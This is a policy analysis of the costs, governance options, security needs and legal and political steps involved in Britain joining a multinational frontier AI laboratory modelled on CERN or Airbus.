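In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations in training. Grok 4 used an estimated five times that number in 2025. By the memo's accounting, Grok 4 cost about $96 million for every 10^26 operations. At the rental prices assumed earlier, 10^26 operations would cost $170 million to $340 million. Either way, most of Anthropic's final training runs probably cost less than a third of the $1.15 billion the memo projects for the leading run of 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expected runs costing $5 billion to $10 billion by then.

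The memo's projection could still prove accurate, because it concerns the most expensive run in the world and another company may have carried out a run that expensive. But a joint project would only need to pay for the cheapest run that reaches the frontier, and Kaplan's statement suggests that this costs far less than the memo implies.

His statement also strengthens the memo's case for pooling in one respect. The memo found 79,000 H100-equivalents in the G7 countries outside the United States. At the efficiency assumed earlier, these could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about two months if governments and companies gave up every chip and the links between sites were fast enough. At OpenAI's 2024 ratio, all the research leading up to the run would take the same chips about 20 months.

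Frontier laboratories are still expensive to run, even when their final training runs are cheap. Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, partly to serve customers but also to find the methods that keep its training runs small. Kaplan describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A newcomer without those methods would have to repeat many of the experiments or hire people who already know the results. Leicht calls such hiring "somewhat legal industrial espionage" and expects it to become harder as companies restrict what each employee can see. If better methods are responsible for most recent progress, as Kaplan argues, the project has a reason to spend heavily on experienced researchers, even at the prices Leicht describes.

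A different problem with Leicht's compute target is that the leaders will reach it first. Some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI was planning for a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. A joint project that began in 2027 and met its four-year target would have as much power in 2031 as each of the leaders was expected to have in 2026. Its newer chips would do more computation per gigawatt, but so would the leaders' new chips. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

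That growth may slow. Epoch AI argues that the leading developers cannot keep quadrupling their computing power for long unless AI transforms the economy. A slowdown would give a joint project time to catch up. For now, demand is pushing prices up, and the cost of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

The future cost of a frontier model is very uncertain. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets for AI. In one, the cost of training and running capable models falls sharply and many companies catch up. In another, each generation needs more chips, data and money than the last, and only the largest technology companies can compete. Member governments could afford a joint model if costs fall, but they would also have many other suppliers to choose from. If costs keep rising, they would have the strongest reason to want their own model but would be least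 able to pay for it.

### Other estimates

Published estimates for Europe range from €50 billion to €800 billion, but they do not all cover the same thing. The lowest comes from Jakob Uszkoreit, a co-inventor of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. In June 2026 he said he wanted to build a European AI with a team of colleagues and would need €50 billion (*KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen*, 2026). He would spend most of it on computing power, which he would rent at first and later own. At Leicht's price per chip, €50 billion would buy about 600,000 Blackwell chips, or 1.5 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That much computing power might be enough for a strong model, but the project would fall behind again unless it raised more money.

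The highest figure for building a European frontier model is about €800 billion over three years, or about €267 billion a year, more than twice Leicht's annual figure. It appears in *Where is Europe's AI boom?*, a column by the economics journalist Soumaya Keynes, who attributes the idea only to "some" and finds it fanciful. She doesn't list what the money would buy, and no published budget that matches it has come to light, so the figure is not a useful basis for planning.

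Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said after a summit in Dublin on 13 November 2026 that AI companies across the EU need €500 billion for advanced models, chips and other hardware, according to Anews' *EU needs AI investments worth €500bn, von der Leyen says* (2026). The figure resembles Leicht's estimate but has a different scope. Trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026) reported that the money would come from private investors and the EU's next long-term budget. Twelve days later, CNA's *EU plans 50 billion euro investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported a plan to invest €50 billion, a tenth of that sum, in AI and quantum computing combined.

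Some experts have concluded that Europe should spend its money on things other than a frontier model. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), an independent plan by a group of researchers and former officials, concentrates on guaranteed access to foreign models because of the "extremely high costs" of a successful European one. The plan still asks Europe to commit €100 billion to raise its share of the world's computing capacity from 5% to 15% by 2030 and to attract €1.5 trillion from private investors, according to Tech.eu's *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) had already judged that EU budgets could not cover the cost of catching up with the big technology companies' computing centres. It also argued that Europe lacked the large business market that a developer needs to recover its training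 costs, a problem that more public computers would not solve.

The money governments have agreed to pool is far smaller than any of these estimates. European countries have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab, a public-private venture to work on frontier models, due to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. It is the closest thing yet to a funded joint frontier project, and will start with just over €1 billion. That would pay for a training run of 10^26 operations with money left over, but not for the $1.7 billion to $3.4 billion of research compute that would accompany such a run at OpenAI's 2024 ratio. *Frontier AI Initiative*, from the Brussels think tank International Center for Future Generations, cites an Epoch AI estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be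 able to do frontier training from 2027. The new lab would barely meet that threshold, and only if it spent almost all its money on training.

### A treaty laboratory or a company

Advocates of a joint project usually cite two European precedents. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is an international organisation that governments set up by treaty. Airbus began in 1970 as a partnership between French and German aircraft makers, with heavy government support, and is now a listed company. France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of it.

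| | Treaty laboratory, as at CERN | Company with state shareholders, as at Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Member states must ratify the treaty before the organisation exists | Can start as soon as the founders sign a contract |
| Secrecy | CERN has to make its results public | Keeps its designs secret from competitors |
| Voting | One vote for each member state | Votes in proportion to shares |
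| Ownership | The organisation holds its facilities for its members | The company owns the product, and states own shares |
| Access | Scientists from member states use the facilities | Anyone who can pay may buy, subject to export rules |

CERN's founders signed its convention in July 1953, and it came into force about 15 months later, in September 1954. That was quick for a treaty, but at the recent rate of growth, the computing power that chipmakers sell each quarter triples in 15 months. CERN also plans over decades. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it started up in 2008.

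Airbus moved faster at first. France and Germany agreed to build the A300 airliner in 1969, and it first flew in 1972. But Airbus didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing, its American competitor, until 2003. Boeing's designs stayed in production for decades, which gave Airbus time to catch up. AI developers replace their models every few months, so governments can't assume that a joint AI project could catch up the same way.

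The strongest objection to copying CERN is that a frontier AI project would need secrecy. CERN's convention requires it to publish its results and forbids work for military purposes. A frontier project under the same rules would reveal its methods to OpenAI and DeepSeek and could not serve its members' armed forces, although Abecassis and colleagues list stronger military capabilities among the benefits of a joint project. They recognise that AI developers depend on trade secrets more than patents, and want the founding agreement to protect secrets that members develop together. The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* uses CERN as a model for shared computing infrastructure under democratic oversight. Governments could copy the shared infrastructure and oversight but write different rules on publication.

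A company can keep secrets more easily, because it has no duty to publish and can limit who sees the model's weights. State shareholders would weaken this advantage if each demanded detailed reports. Leicht proposes putting a small office between the company and each government. A senior official, whom he calls a "project czar", would lead a team of AI policy specialists modelled on the British taskforce that became AISI. The teams would explain the project to ministers and warn the company when its plans conflicted with national policy. They would have no role in the research, but they would still hold sensitive information, and a project with ten members would have ten such teams.

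Neither Leicht nor the Oxford memo gives voting rules. At CERN each member state has one vote, but contributions depend on national income, so Germany pays far more than Portugal for the same vote. Members accept this for a budget of somewhat more than a billion Swiss francs a year, but would be less likely to for a project costing nearly a hundred times as much. Votes in proportion to shares would satisfy the largest contributors but could leave small members with little control over a model they depend on. One compromise would be to leave research and hiring to the company's managers, decide budgets by weighted votes, and require a larger majority to release the weights, cut off a member or sell the company.

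Leicht would keep the number of voters down by giving full votes only to the core coalition. Other countries could pay for guaranteed access one level below that of full members. The memo also proposes different levels of membership, from founders to research partners, and warns against the long search for consensus that has slowed other international projects.

Work on an AI model is harder to divide between countries than work on an aircraft. Airbus could give each country a part to make, and British factories still build its wings, but a model has no comparable part that a separate team can make and deliver. Both plans therefore separate the research from the computers. The memo proposes a few core research sites. Leicht would spread the laboratory across several cities to suit potential recruits, and put data centres in many member countries. If each government demanded its own research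 centre, the teams would probably be too small to compete.

A country could own a share of the project without getting access to its model, or get access without owning a share. Under Leicht's plan, governments would take most of the early risk and own the company, then sell some of their shares if it succeeded. Limits on selling early would discourage members from leaving. A share would entitle a government to votes and perhaps dividends, but not to a copy of the model. Britain's history with Airbus shows that a country can also take part in a project without owning any of it. The British government withdrew in 1969, but a British company stayed on to make the wings. Britain returned as a 20% partner in 1979, and BAE Systems sold that stake in 2006, which ended British ownership but left the factories in Britain.

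The memo proposes giving members access through licences, either equally or in proportion to their contributions. Founders could also choose to run the model centrally or release it openly. Running it centrally would protect the weights best, but the host country could then switch the service off, a risk that members would be paying to avoid. For the project to provide sovereignty, each member would need the right to keep an encrypted copy of the model, the keys to run it, and enough chips at home to do so. Every extra copy would be another target for thieves, so members that wanted both security and independence would have to pay for their own well-guarded data centres.

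## What the UK would have to contribute

If the EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and South Korea split a $500 billion project in proportion to the size of their economies, Britain would pay about $57 billion over four years. That is about £10.6 billion a year, more than the average annual budget of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder. Britain would also have to find a secure site, several hundred skilled people and a legal way to join, and no single minister controls all of these.

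### Britain's share of the cost

The table divides Leicht's round total of $500 billion by economic output, using rounded estimates for 2026 at market exchange rates.

| Member | Output | Share | Contribution over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | $22.0 trillion | 59.6% | $298 billion |
| Japan | $4.4 trillion | 11.9% | $60 billion |
| United Kingdom | $4.2 trillion | 11.4% | $57 billion |
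| Canada | $2.4 trillion | 6.5% | $33 billion |
| Australia | $2.0 trillion | 5.4% | $27 billion |
| South Korea | $1.9 trillion | 5.1% | $26 billion |

Official forecasts support the British figure. LBC's *Budget 2026 forecasts* (2026) reports that public debt will pass £3 trillion in 2026–27, when it should be about 95% of output. That implies output of roughly £3.16 trillion, or $4.2 trillion at $1.34 to the pound. Exchange rates could change Britain's contribution by a few billion dollars, so $55–60 billion is a reasonable range.

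Britain's share depends more on which countries join than on the exchange rate. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join. If Britain joined but Japan and South Korea did not, its share would rise to about $69 billion, or £12.8 billion a year.

Leicht's total includes $80 billion to keep voters' support, which each government would presumably spend at home. Britain's share of that is about $9 billion. But the largest item in the total is chips, which Britain would have to import.

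Abecassis and colleagues propose letting members contribute in kind as well as in money, so Britain would want credit for AISI and Isambard-AI. AISI's annual budget of £66 million is 0.6% of Britain's £10.6 billion contribution. Isambard-AI's 5,300 H100-equivalents are about 0.6% of the roughly 850,000 that would be Britain's share of the project's chips. Even if the partners valued AISI at ten times what it costs, Britain would still owe about 94% of its contribution in other forms, mostly cash.

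### Research, defence and the fiscal rules

The next table compares Britain's yearly payment with several public budgets, first for the full project and then for one a tenth the size.

| Comparison | Full project (£10.6 billion a year) | One-tenth project (£1.06 billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| UKRI, £9.65 billion a year | 110% | 11% |
| Science, technology and defence research programme, £21.5 billion a year | 49% | 5% |
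| AI funding in the 2025 Spending Review, £0.5 billion a year | 21 times | 2.1 times |
| Core defence budget, about £62 billion in 2026–27 | 17% | 1.7% |
| Margin under the stability rule, £15 billion | 71% | 7% |
| Margin under the investment rule, £24 billion | 44% | 4% |

The research figures are averages over four years. City AM's *R&D and AI push faces delivery questions* gives UKRI's settlement as £38.6 billion, and The Star's *UK announces fund for science, tech and defence* (2025) gives the wider programme as £86 billion by 2030. The £2 billion for AI comes from the Henry Royce Institute's *Spending Review 2025* (2025). The defence figure relies on Parkinson's *Budget confirms that huge rises in military spending are damaging action*. Parkinson campaigns against military spending but takes his numbers from Treasury documents, which show a total of £90 billion on the widest definition,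 over £28 billion more than the core budget.

The last two rows show how far the government expects to beat its fiscal rules in 2029–30, according to HM Treasury's *Budget 2026*. The stability rule requires revenue to cover day-to-day spending. The investment rule requires the government's financial liabilities, minus its financial assets, to be falling relative to the economy. The percentages count the whole payment against each rule, though it wouldn't all count against both.

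About 35% of Leicht's budget is for staff, rented computers, electricity, AI agents and public support, which are mostly day-to-day costs. Britain's share of that would be about £3.7 billion a year, a quarter of the margin under the stability rule. The figure could be lower because public accounts treat much research as investment. If the government borrowed the full £42.5 billion at 5%, interest would eventually add about £2.1 billion a year.

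Buying shares in a company would count less against the investment rule, because the government would own an asset that offset its borrowing. But the official statisticians would have to agree that the shares were worth what Britain paid. They might well treat much of the money as a grant if the company were a laboratory with no product and few likely customers.

Britain could therefore probably join without breaking either fiscal rule, but joining would use up much of its protection against the next shock. War in the Middle East has already cut the margin under the stability rule by more than £8 billion since March, according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's independent forecaster, expects debt interest to average £14 billion a year more than it forecast in the spring.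 Taxes are heading for a record share of output, and debt for its highest since the early 1960s.

A payment this large would have to come from the Spending Review due in 2027, which will set departments' budgets for several years. New money would probably be available from about April 2028, and Parliament would still vote on it annually. The armed forces would compete for the same money. Investment Week reports that John Healey, the chancellor, postponed his defence spending plans until that review. The plans would raise defence spending to 3% of output by 2030 and 3.5% by 2035. At today's output, the rise from 3% to 3.5% would cost about £16 billion a year, so the AI project would cost two-thirds as much. Ministers could try to count part of the project as defence, but a model for hospitals and tax offices would be hard to present to NATO as military spending.

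The one-tenth project is more affordable. The government could pay £1.06 billion a year by roughly tripling its current AI funding, and an initial sum could come from existing budgets before the review. But if the smaller project divided its money as Leicht does, it would have about 300,000 Blackwell chips, or 750,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Brookings warns that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars each are unlikely to make much difference. A shared $50 billion project would avoid the scattering but still be small compared with the leaders. It makes most sense as a first stage, after which members could use the resulting model to decide whether to pay for the rest.

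### A site and its electricity

Britain's share of the project's 5–6 GW would be about 0.6 GW, roughly one very large site. That is a fifth of the data-centre capacity techUK expects the country to add by 2030.

The government couldn't simply rent this space from a hyperscaler. Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to rely as little as possible on foreign-owned computers, because the owners could withdraw them or tamper with the model. American-owned data centres wouldn't meet that requirement, even if they were in Britain.

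Leicht mentions "deindustrialised high-power zones" in Germany "and perhaps Britain" as places to build quickly. Former power stations and heavy factories sometimes still have large grid connections, which can save years of waiting for a new one. The government also controls some suitable land, including Culham in Oxfordshire, the first AI Growth Zone, which belongs to the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Ministers originally planned 100 MW there, rising to 500 MW. A 500 MW site would hold about four-fifths of Britain's share.

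Time is a problem even on public land. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that 18 to 24 months is realistic for a big data centre, but Britain's average is 34 months. At that pace, a site approved in January 2027 would open around November 2029, leaving only 14 months of a four-year project. Faster planning and grid connections would help, but ministers would have to impose them on several departments.

Electricity would be the main continuing cost. Using 0.6 GW all year would cost about $0.4 billion at the American price used earlier and $1.7 billion at four times that price. If Britain promised its partners power at the American price, the subsidy would cost nearly £1 billion a year. The partners might count that towards Britain's contribution, but they could point out that Canada or Finland would be cheaper.

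Britain may do better to pay for training computers abroad and build a smaller site at home for inference, which would be useful whichever model it ran. Chatham House recommends having enough computing power in Britain to run essential services, with any surplus going to start-ups, universities and technology shared with other middle powers. Coleman and Lawrence, in *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, propose giving the government six months to identify which services need this protection and publish a target for the chips and power to run them.

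### Staff, pay and visas

Leicht's laboratory would have about 3,150 staff, and Britain's proportional share would be about 360. AISI has just over 100 technical staff. Sending half of them would fill about a seventh of Britain's places and badly weaken AISI's testing of other companies' models.

Secondment is the quickest way to supply some people. A secondee joins the project for perhaps two years but keeps their existing job and pension. The government could arrange this for civil servants within a few months, and for academics if it paid universities to replace them. It could not second Google DeepMind's researchers unless Google agreed.

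Pay is a harder problem. AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service. Leicht's budget allows about £2.5 million a year for each member of his largest group of staff, 17 times as much. Public bodies normally need the Treasury's approval to pay anyone much more than the prime minister earns, so Britain would need either a blanket exemption or an employer outside the civil service. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, has more freedom over pay than most public bodies, but not enough to offer salaries close to £2.5 million.

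The project's legal form also affects pay. A company owned by several governments but controlled by none might fall outside British public-sector pay rules. Staff of a treaty organisation often pay no national income tax on their salaries, as at CERN. To someone in Britain's 45% tax band, a tax-free £1 million is worth about £1.8 million before tax. The exemption would cut the wage bill considerably, but ministers would have to defend tax-free salaries of that size on a public project.

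Visas would cost little by comparison. At 2025 rates, five-year Global Talent visas for 300 foreign recruits would cost about £1.8 million, and the government could waive the fees. It could also give these recruits the one-day decisions that Sovereign AI's companies already receive. Ministers usually put changes to the Immigration Rules before Parliament at least 21 days before they take effect, so these measures could be in place within two or three months.

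### Protecting the model

A thief who copies a model's weights gets most of what the project paid for. The weights are small enough to steal quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. The time needed to copy it depends on the speed of the connection out of the building:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes,

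8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^6 bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A laboratory can therefore make theft much harder by limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. The slower connection could still carry written answers to about 600 people at once, because text is compact. It could not serve a whole country, so each member would need separate, well-guarded machines with faster connections.

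The laboratory would need other defences against spies and its own staff. It could require two people to approve any access to the weights, keep the weights encrypted except while the chips are using them, and run the training network without a direct connection to the internet. RAND, an American research institute, set out five levels of security for model weights in 2024. The highest is meant to withstand a determined operation by the most capable states, and RAND judged that no developer could yet achieve it. A middle-power model would attract such attackers, so members should assume that one might succeed.

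Britain could contribute unusual expertise in security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on defending their networks and in 2023 led work on international guidelines for building AI systems securely. Its parent agency, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, could warn the laboratory about foreign hackers and test its defences with simulated attacks. The National Protective Security Authority, part of MI5, advises on protecting buildings and on dealing with staff who might become a threat.

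GCHQ's involvement could also worry the partners, because GCHQ works very closely with America's National Security Agency and one purpose of the project is to reduce American control. The agreement would probably have to let GCHQ test the defences without giving it the encryption keys or a copy of the model. France, Germany and the other partners would want their own agencies to check the work.

Vetting a multinational staff would take longer than hiring them. Britain normally expects about five years' UK residence for the security clearance that gives regular access to secret material, and about ten for the highest level. Many of the researchers the project wanted would not meet these requirements because they had lived in California. Partners could accept one another's clearances, but they would have no reliable way to check the background of someone who had spent a career outside the partner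 countries.

The laboratory could partly avoid this by giving most staff access to code and small experiments and restricting the weights to a small vetted team. If that team had 200 people, Britain could vet most of its share of them within several months. Restricting access would slow research somewhat, since people learn a lot by examining the full model.

British law already provides some protection. The National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for a foreign power, and lets ministers declare sensitive sites "prohibited places" by regulation. According to 10 Downing Street, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has not yet passed, will cover data centres and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The government has good reason to finish this work anyway. Burnham suspects that attackers used AI tools to break into the Department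 for Work and Pensions in November, and he has ordered a review of every department's defences.

### A treaty or a company

Britain could join a company much faster than it could ratify a treaty. Registering a company takes about a day, but the shareholders' agreement might take several months. A government department can often use existing powers to fund research or industry, at least for the first stage, but spending £10 billion a year indefinitely would need clearer authority from Parliament.

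A new public body under its own Act would take longer. The government introduced the bill to create ARIA in March 2021, and the agency formally came into being 22 months later, in January 2023. The Act exempted ARIA from freedom of information requests, and a British AI laboratory with secrets to protect would want the same exemption.

For a treaty, the Foreign Office would negotiate the text and then put it before Parliament for 21 sitting days. The House of Commons could delay ratification by objecting, and could do so repeatedly. The parliamentary stage usually lasts only a month or two. Agreeing the text and waiting for other members to ratify it would take most of the time.

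A treaty would still be worth having because it could settle matters that a company's founders can't. Countries that relied on computers in Britain would want it to promise not to seize the site, cut off the power or use its export laws to block their copies of the model. Britain would want the same promises from other hosts. After the American order in June 2026, nobody would accept a clause that let a host suspend access on national security grounds without consulting the others. Members could start with a company and negotiate the treaty while the company hired staff and rented chips.

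*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a different partnership, a joint public and private project led by the United States, which would offer allies access to advanced chips as an incentive to join. According to the paper, such institutions are likely to take years or decades to build. Britain might find this partnership easier to join, but the United States would control the model.

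### Subsidies, copyright and NHS data

Under the Subsidy Control Act 2022, a public body must check that a subsidy serves a public purpose and doesn't distort competition more than necessary. It must refer the largest subsidies to the Competition and Markets Authority, which normally reports within 30 working days. Its advice isn't binding, and the Act has exemptions for national security. An investment on terms that a private investor would accept isn't a subsidy, but few private investors would accept Leicht's terms. The Act would delay a British contribution by perhaps three months, if officials did the analysis properly.

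Britain also has subsidy obligations under its trade agreement with the EU. In November 2026, both sides confirmed that the agreement was working (Council of the EU, *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom*, 2026). If Britain and the EU were partners in the project, neither would have much reason to complain about the other's payments, but a rival such as Mistral could still challenge the payments in court.

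Copyright law could determine where the project trains its model. British law lets researchers copy works for computer analysis without permission only if the research is non-commercial. EU law allows such copying for any purpose unless the owner has opted out, and Japanese law is even more permissive. A company that intended to sell access to its model would therefore face less legal risk if it pre-trained the model in France or Japan.

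The project might be able to train its model abroad and then bring it into Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that an image model trained abroad was not itself an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures, rejecting that part of a claim by the photo agency Getty Images. Getty won permission to appeal. To host the training with confidence, Britain would need either to license the works or to pass an Act widening the copyright exception. Ministers began consulting on a wider exception in December 2024 and met fierce opposition from musicians, authors and publishers. A new Act would probably take one to two years.

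Health data is the most distinctive thing Britain could offer. The NHS has decades of records covering almost the whole population, which few partners could match. Chatham House calls NHS and other public data a "potentially decisive asset" that fragmented systems and a lack of public trust have kept inaccessible.

Such work can stall over permission to use patient data, even when the data stays inside the NHS. In an earlier project, researchers trained a model called Foresight on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, inside a secure NHS system, to predict patients' future health. NHS England paused the project in June 2025 after doctors' leaders complained that they had not been properly consulted about the use of GP data collected for research on Covid-19.

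Training a shared frontier model on patient records would pose a harder privacy problem, because models can memorise parts of their training data and every member would hold a copy. Removing names would not fully solve this, since a rare illness and a few dates can identify someone. Leaving patient records out of the main training run would be safer. The NHS could later adapt a copy of the finished model inside its own secure system and keep that version in Britain. Partners would receive the methods and test results, but not the records. This approach would fit existing approval procedures better and work just as well with an open-weight model that Britain had downloaded.

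### Joining EU programmes

The EU would pay about 60% of the six-member project, so its programmes are the obvious place to start. Britain joined EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme, in May 2024. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Exploring EU-UK Collaboration on AI* (2024), this gave British scientists access to European machines and let them bid for grants from a programme with a budget of about €7 billion.

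Britain's membership is partial because it joined through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, but did not at the time join Digital Europe, the separate fund that helps pay for the machines. Horizon Europe ends in 2027, and Britain will have to negotiate a place in its successor, which starts in 2028, to remain involved. It would need to agree further terms to help own or host European AI computers.

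Such talks can stall for reasons unrelated to science. Britain and the EU agreed in principle in December 2020 that Britain would join Horizon Europe, but a dispute over Northern Ireland delayed its membership until January 2024. Talks on Britain joining SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence loan scheme, broke down in November 2025 over the entry fee.

Relations have improved since then. At their summit on 20 November 2026, Britain and the EU agreed to launch a digital partnership covering AI, according to WAM's *Britain, EU agree to launch a digital partnership* (2026). The EU's similar partnerships with Japan, South Korea and Canada are frameworks for cooperation without large budgets. A digital partnership would give officials a forum to discuss a joint model, but Britain would need a separate agreement to pay for one.

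The deals that the summit did conclude show how long binding agreements take. According to The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough*, leaders agreed in May 2025 to negotiate common rules on food and plants and finished in November 2026, and the rules should apply from 1 March 2028. If an AI agreement also took almost three years, counting from January 2027, it would start in late 2029, about when a new British data centre would open.

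### Who could commit Britain

Until July 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) handled most of the government's work on AI. Burnham abolished it and the post of technology secretary on his first day as prime minister. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, research funding and AI regulation moved to an enlarged business department, while telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service moved to the culture department. AI strategy, the public sector's use of AI, and AISI moved to the centre of government.

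The new central body is the AI Taskforce, in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs it and reports directly to Burnham. The Taskforce itself reports to Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, and to the head of the civil service, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). It will direct and carry out the government's AI strategy, with an emphasis on growth and better public services. The announcement does not mention a joint model or funding for one.

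The AI Taskforce's staff know frontier AI well. Its director general is Ollie Ilott, a founding director of AISI (Civil Service World, *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce*, August 2026). In September Jade Leung became its security adviser as well as AISI's vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

Narayan has more influence than any previous AI minister, because he attends Cabinet. But he is a minister of state, one rank below the secretaries of state who run departments, and he divides his time between the Cabinet Office and the business department. The same two departments share control of the Sovereign AI fund, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. He can propose a joint project but can't promise the Treasury's money, the Home Office's visas or the energy department's electricity.

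On the cost of the reorganisation, Raconteur cites an estimate by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, that each new department costs at least £15 million to set up and far more in lost productivity. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called DSIT's abolition "a big mistake". Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo, was more positive. He told ITPro (*AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*) that an AI minister with Cabinet authority could get departments to work together, though he also feared delays.

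Burnham modelled the AI Taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, which bought Covid vaccines before anyone knew which would work. Coleman and Lawrence attribute the Vaccine Taskforce's success to measurable targets, a protected budget, quick ministerial approval and freedom to take risks. They want the AI Taskforce to have similar powers, including the right to direct other departments and to set objectives for the Foreign Office in AI negotiations. The comparison is limited because the Vaccine Taskforce worked during an emergency and bought products from companies that already knew how to make them. Still, a team that needed several departments' permission would negotiate poorly in a project that depended on speed.

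The new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham announced in late November and will chair, is a better place for the decision. A Cabinet committee's decisions bind the whole government, and departments would find it hard to resist a committee chaired by the prime minister. Burnham's interest in AI is recent. The Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as "largely peripheral" for him when he took office in July. He has since promised to take personal charge of defending Britain against AI's risks, which is a different aim from building a model.

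In practice, Britain could commit to the project only if Burnham and Healey agreed. Burnham could settle the policy in his committee and Healey could provide the money, with the Taskforce negotiating for them. Parliament would then have to approve the funding and, if there was a treaty, allow ministers to ratify it. A general election is due by 2029, so a new government could have to make the largest payments.

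### The steps in order

The table lists the steps in the order Britain would need to start them, though some would run at the same time. The site comes early because it takes the longest to build, and the government could start on it without waiting for partners.

| Step | Decision or law needed | Likely time | Useful without a joint project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a lead negotiator and set limits on cost and control | AI Cabinet committee, with the Treasury's agreement | Weeks | Yes, for talks on access to foreign models |
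| 2. Arrange secondments, fast visas and higher pay | Treasury and Home Office approval, and a change to the Immigration Rules | 2–3 months | Yes, AISI and British start-ups need the same people |
| 3. Set a target for inference in Britain and reserve a site with power | Taskforce plan, then planning and grid approval | 6 months for the target, about 34 months from approval to opening | Yes, the site could run any model |
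| 4. Set security standards and vet a core team | NCSC advice, clearances and regulations to protect the site | 6–12 months | Yes, for other sensitive AI systems |
| 5. Found a company with a first-stage budget | Shareholders' agreement and subsidy assessment | About 6 months | No |
| 6. Settle the rules on copyright and health data | An Act for copyright, and NHS approvals with doctors' support | 1–2 years | Yes |
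| 7. Agree a place in the EU's next research and computing programmes | Agreement with the EU | January 2028 at the earliest | Yes |
| 8. Secure the full contribution | Spending Review 2027, then yearly votes in Parliament | Money from about April 2028 | No |
| 9. Ratify a treaty on hosting, access and withdrawal | Parliamentary scrutiny and ratification by each member | At least 15 months after signing, if it went as fast as CERN's | No |

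## American pressure, chip supply and the problem of staying committed

A joint frontier project would need millions of American-designed chips, and the US government could stop their sale. It could also offer one member a better deal to leave. Leicht thinks the project would collapse under American pressure unless it had some way to resist, and he doubts that Britain would reliably join.

### Who controls the supply of chips

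Several countries contribute to an advanced AI chip. Nvidia or another American company designs the processor. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures it, printing the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor to supply it with data quickly.

| Link | Main suppliers | What Britain has |
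|---|---|---|
| Processor design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (US) | Arm, plus start-ups such as Fractile and OLIX |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands), with optics from Zeiss (Germany) | Vacuum equipment from Edwards, which a Swedish group owns |
| Wafers and chemicals | Mostly Japanese companies | A few specialised producers |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nothing significant |
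| Fabrication and packaging | TSMC and other Taiwanese companies | Nothing at the most advanced level |

Middle powers are strong in chipmaking equipment, materials and memory, but the leading chip designs are American and the leading factories are Taiwanese. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, so it would be very unlikely to supply the project against Washington's wishes.

American export law also covers advanced chips made abroad with American technology. The US government kept this rule's worldwide reach when it revised its chip controls in November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A British company that designed its own advanced AI chip and had TSMC make it could therefore need American permission to sell it.

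Arm, based in Cambridge, is Britain's most important chip company. It designs central processors (CPUs) and licenses the designs to other companies. In Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, an Arm-based CPU coordinates the AI chips, which do most of the calculation. Arm's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026) lists Nvidia, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers.

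Arm would still be a weak source of leverage. Its customers usually have multi-year licences and already hold the designs they are using. Nvidia also sells AI systems with Intel processors. Arm warns investors that customers may look for alternatives if its newer products compete with theirs, and a British threat to cut them off would give them a much stronger reason to look. Arm also relies on outside factories to make the chips it has begun to sell under its own name.

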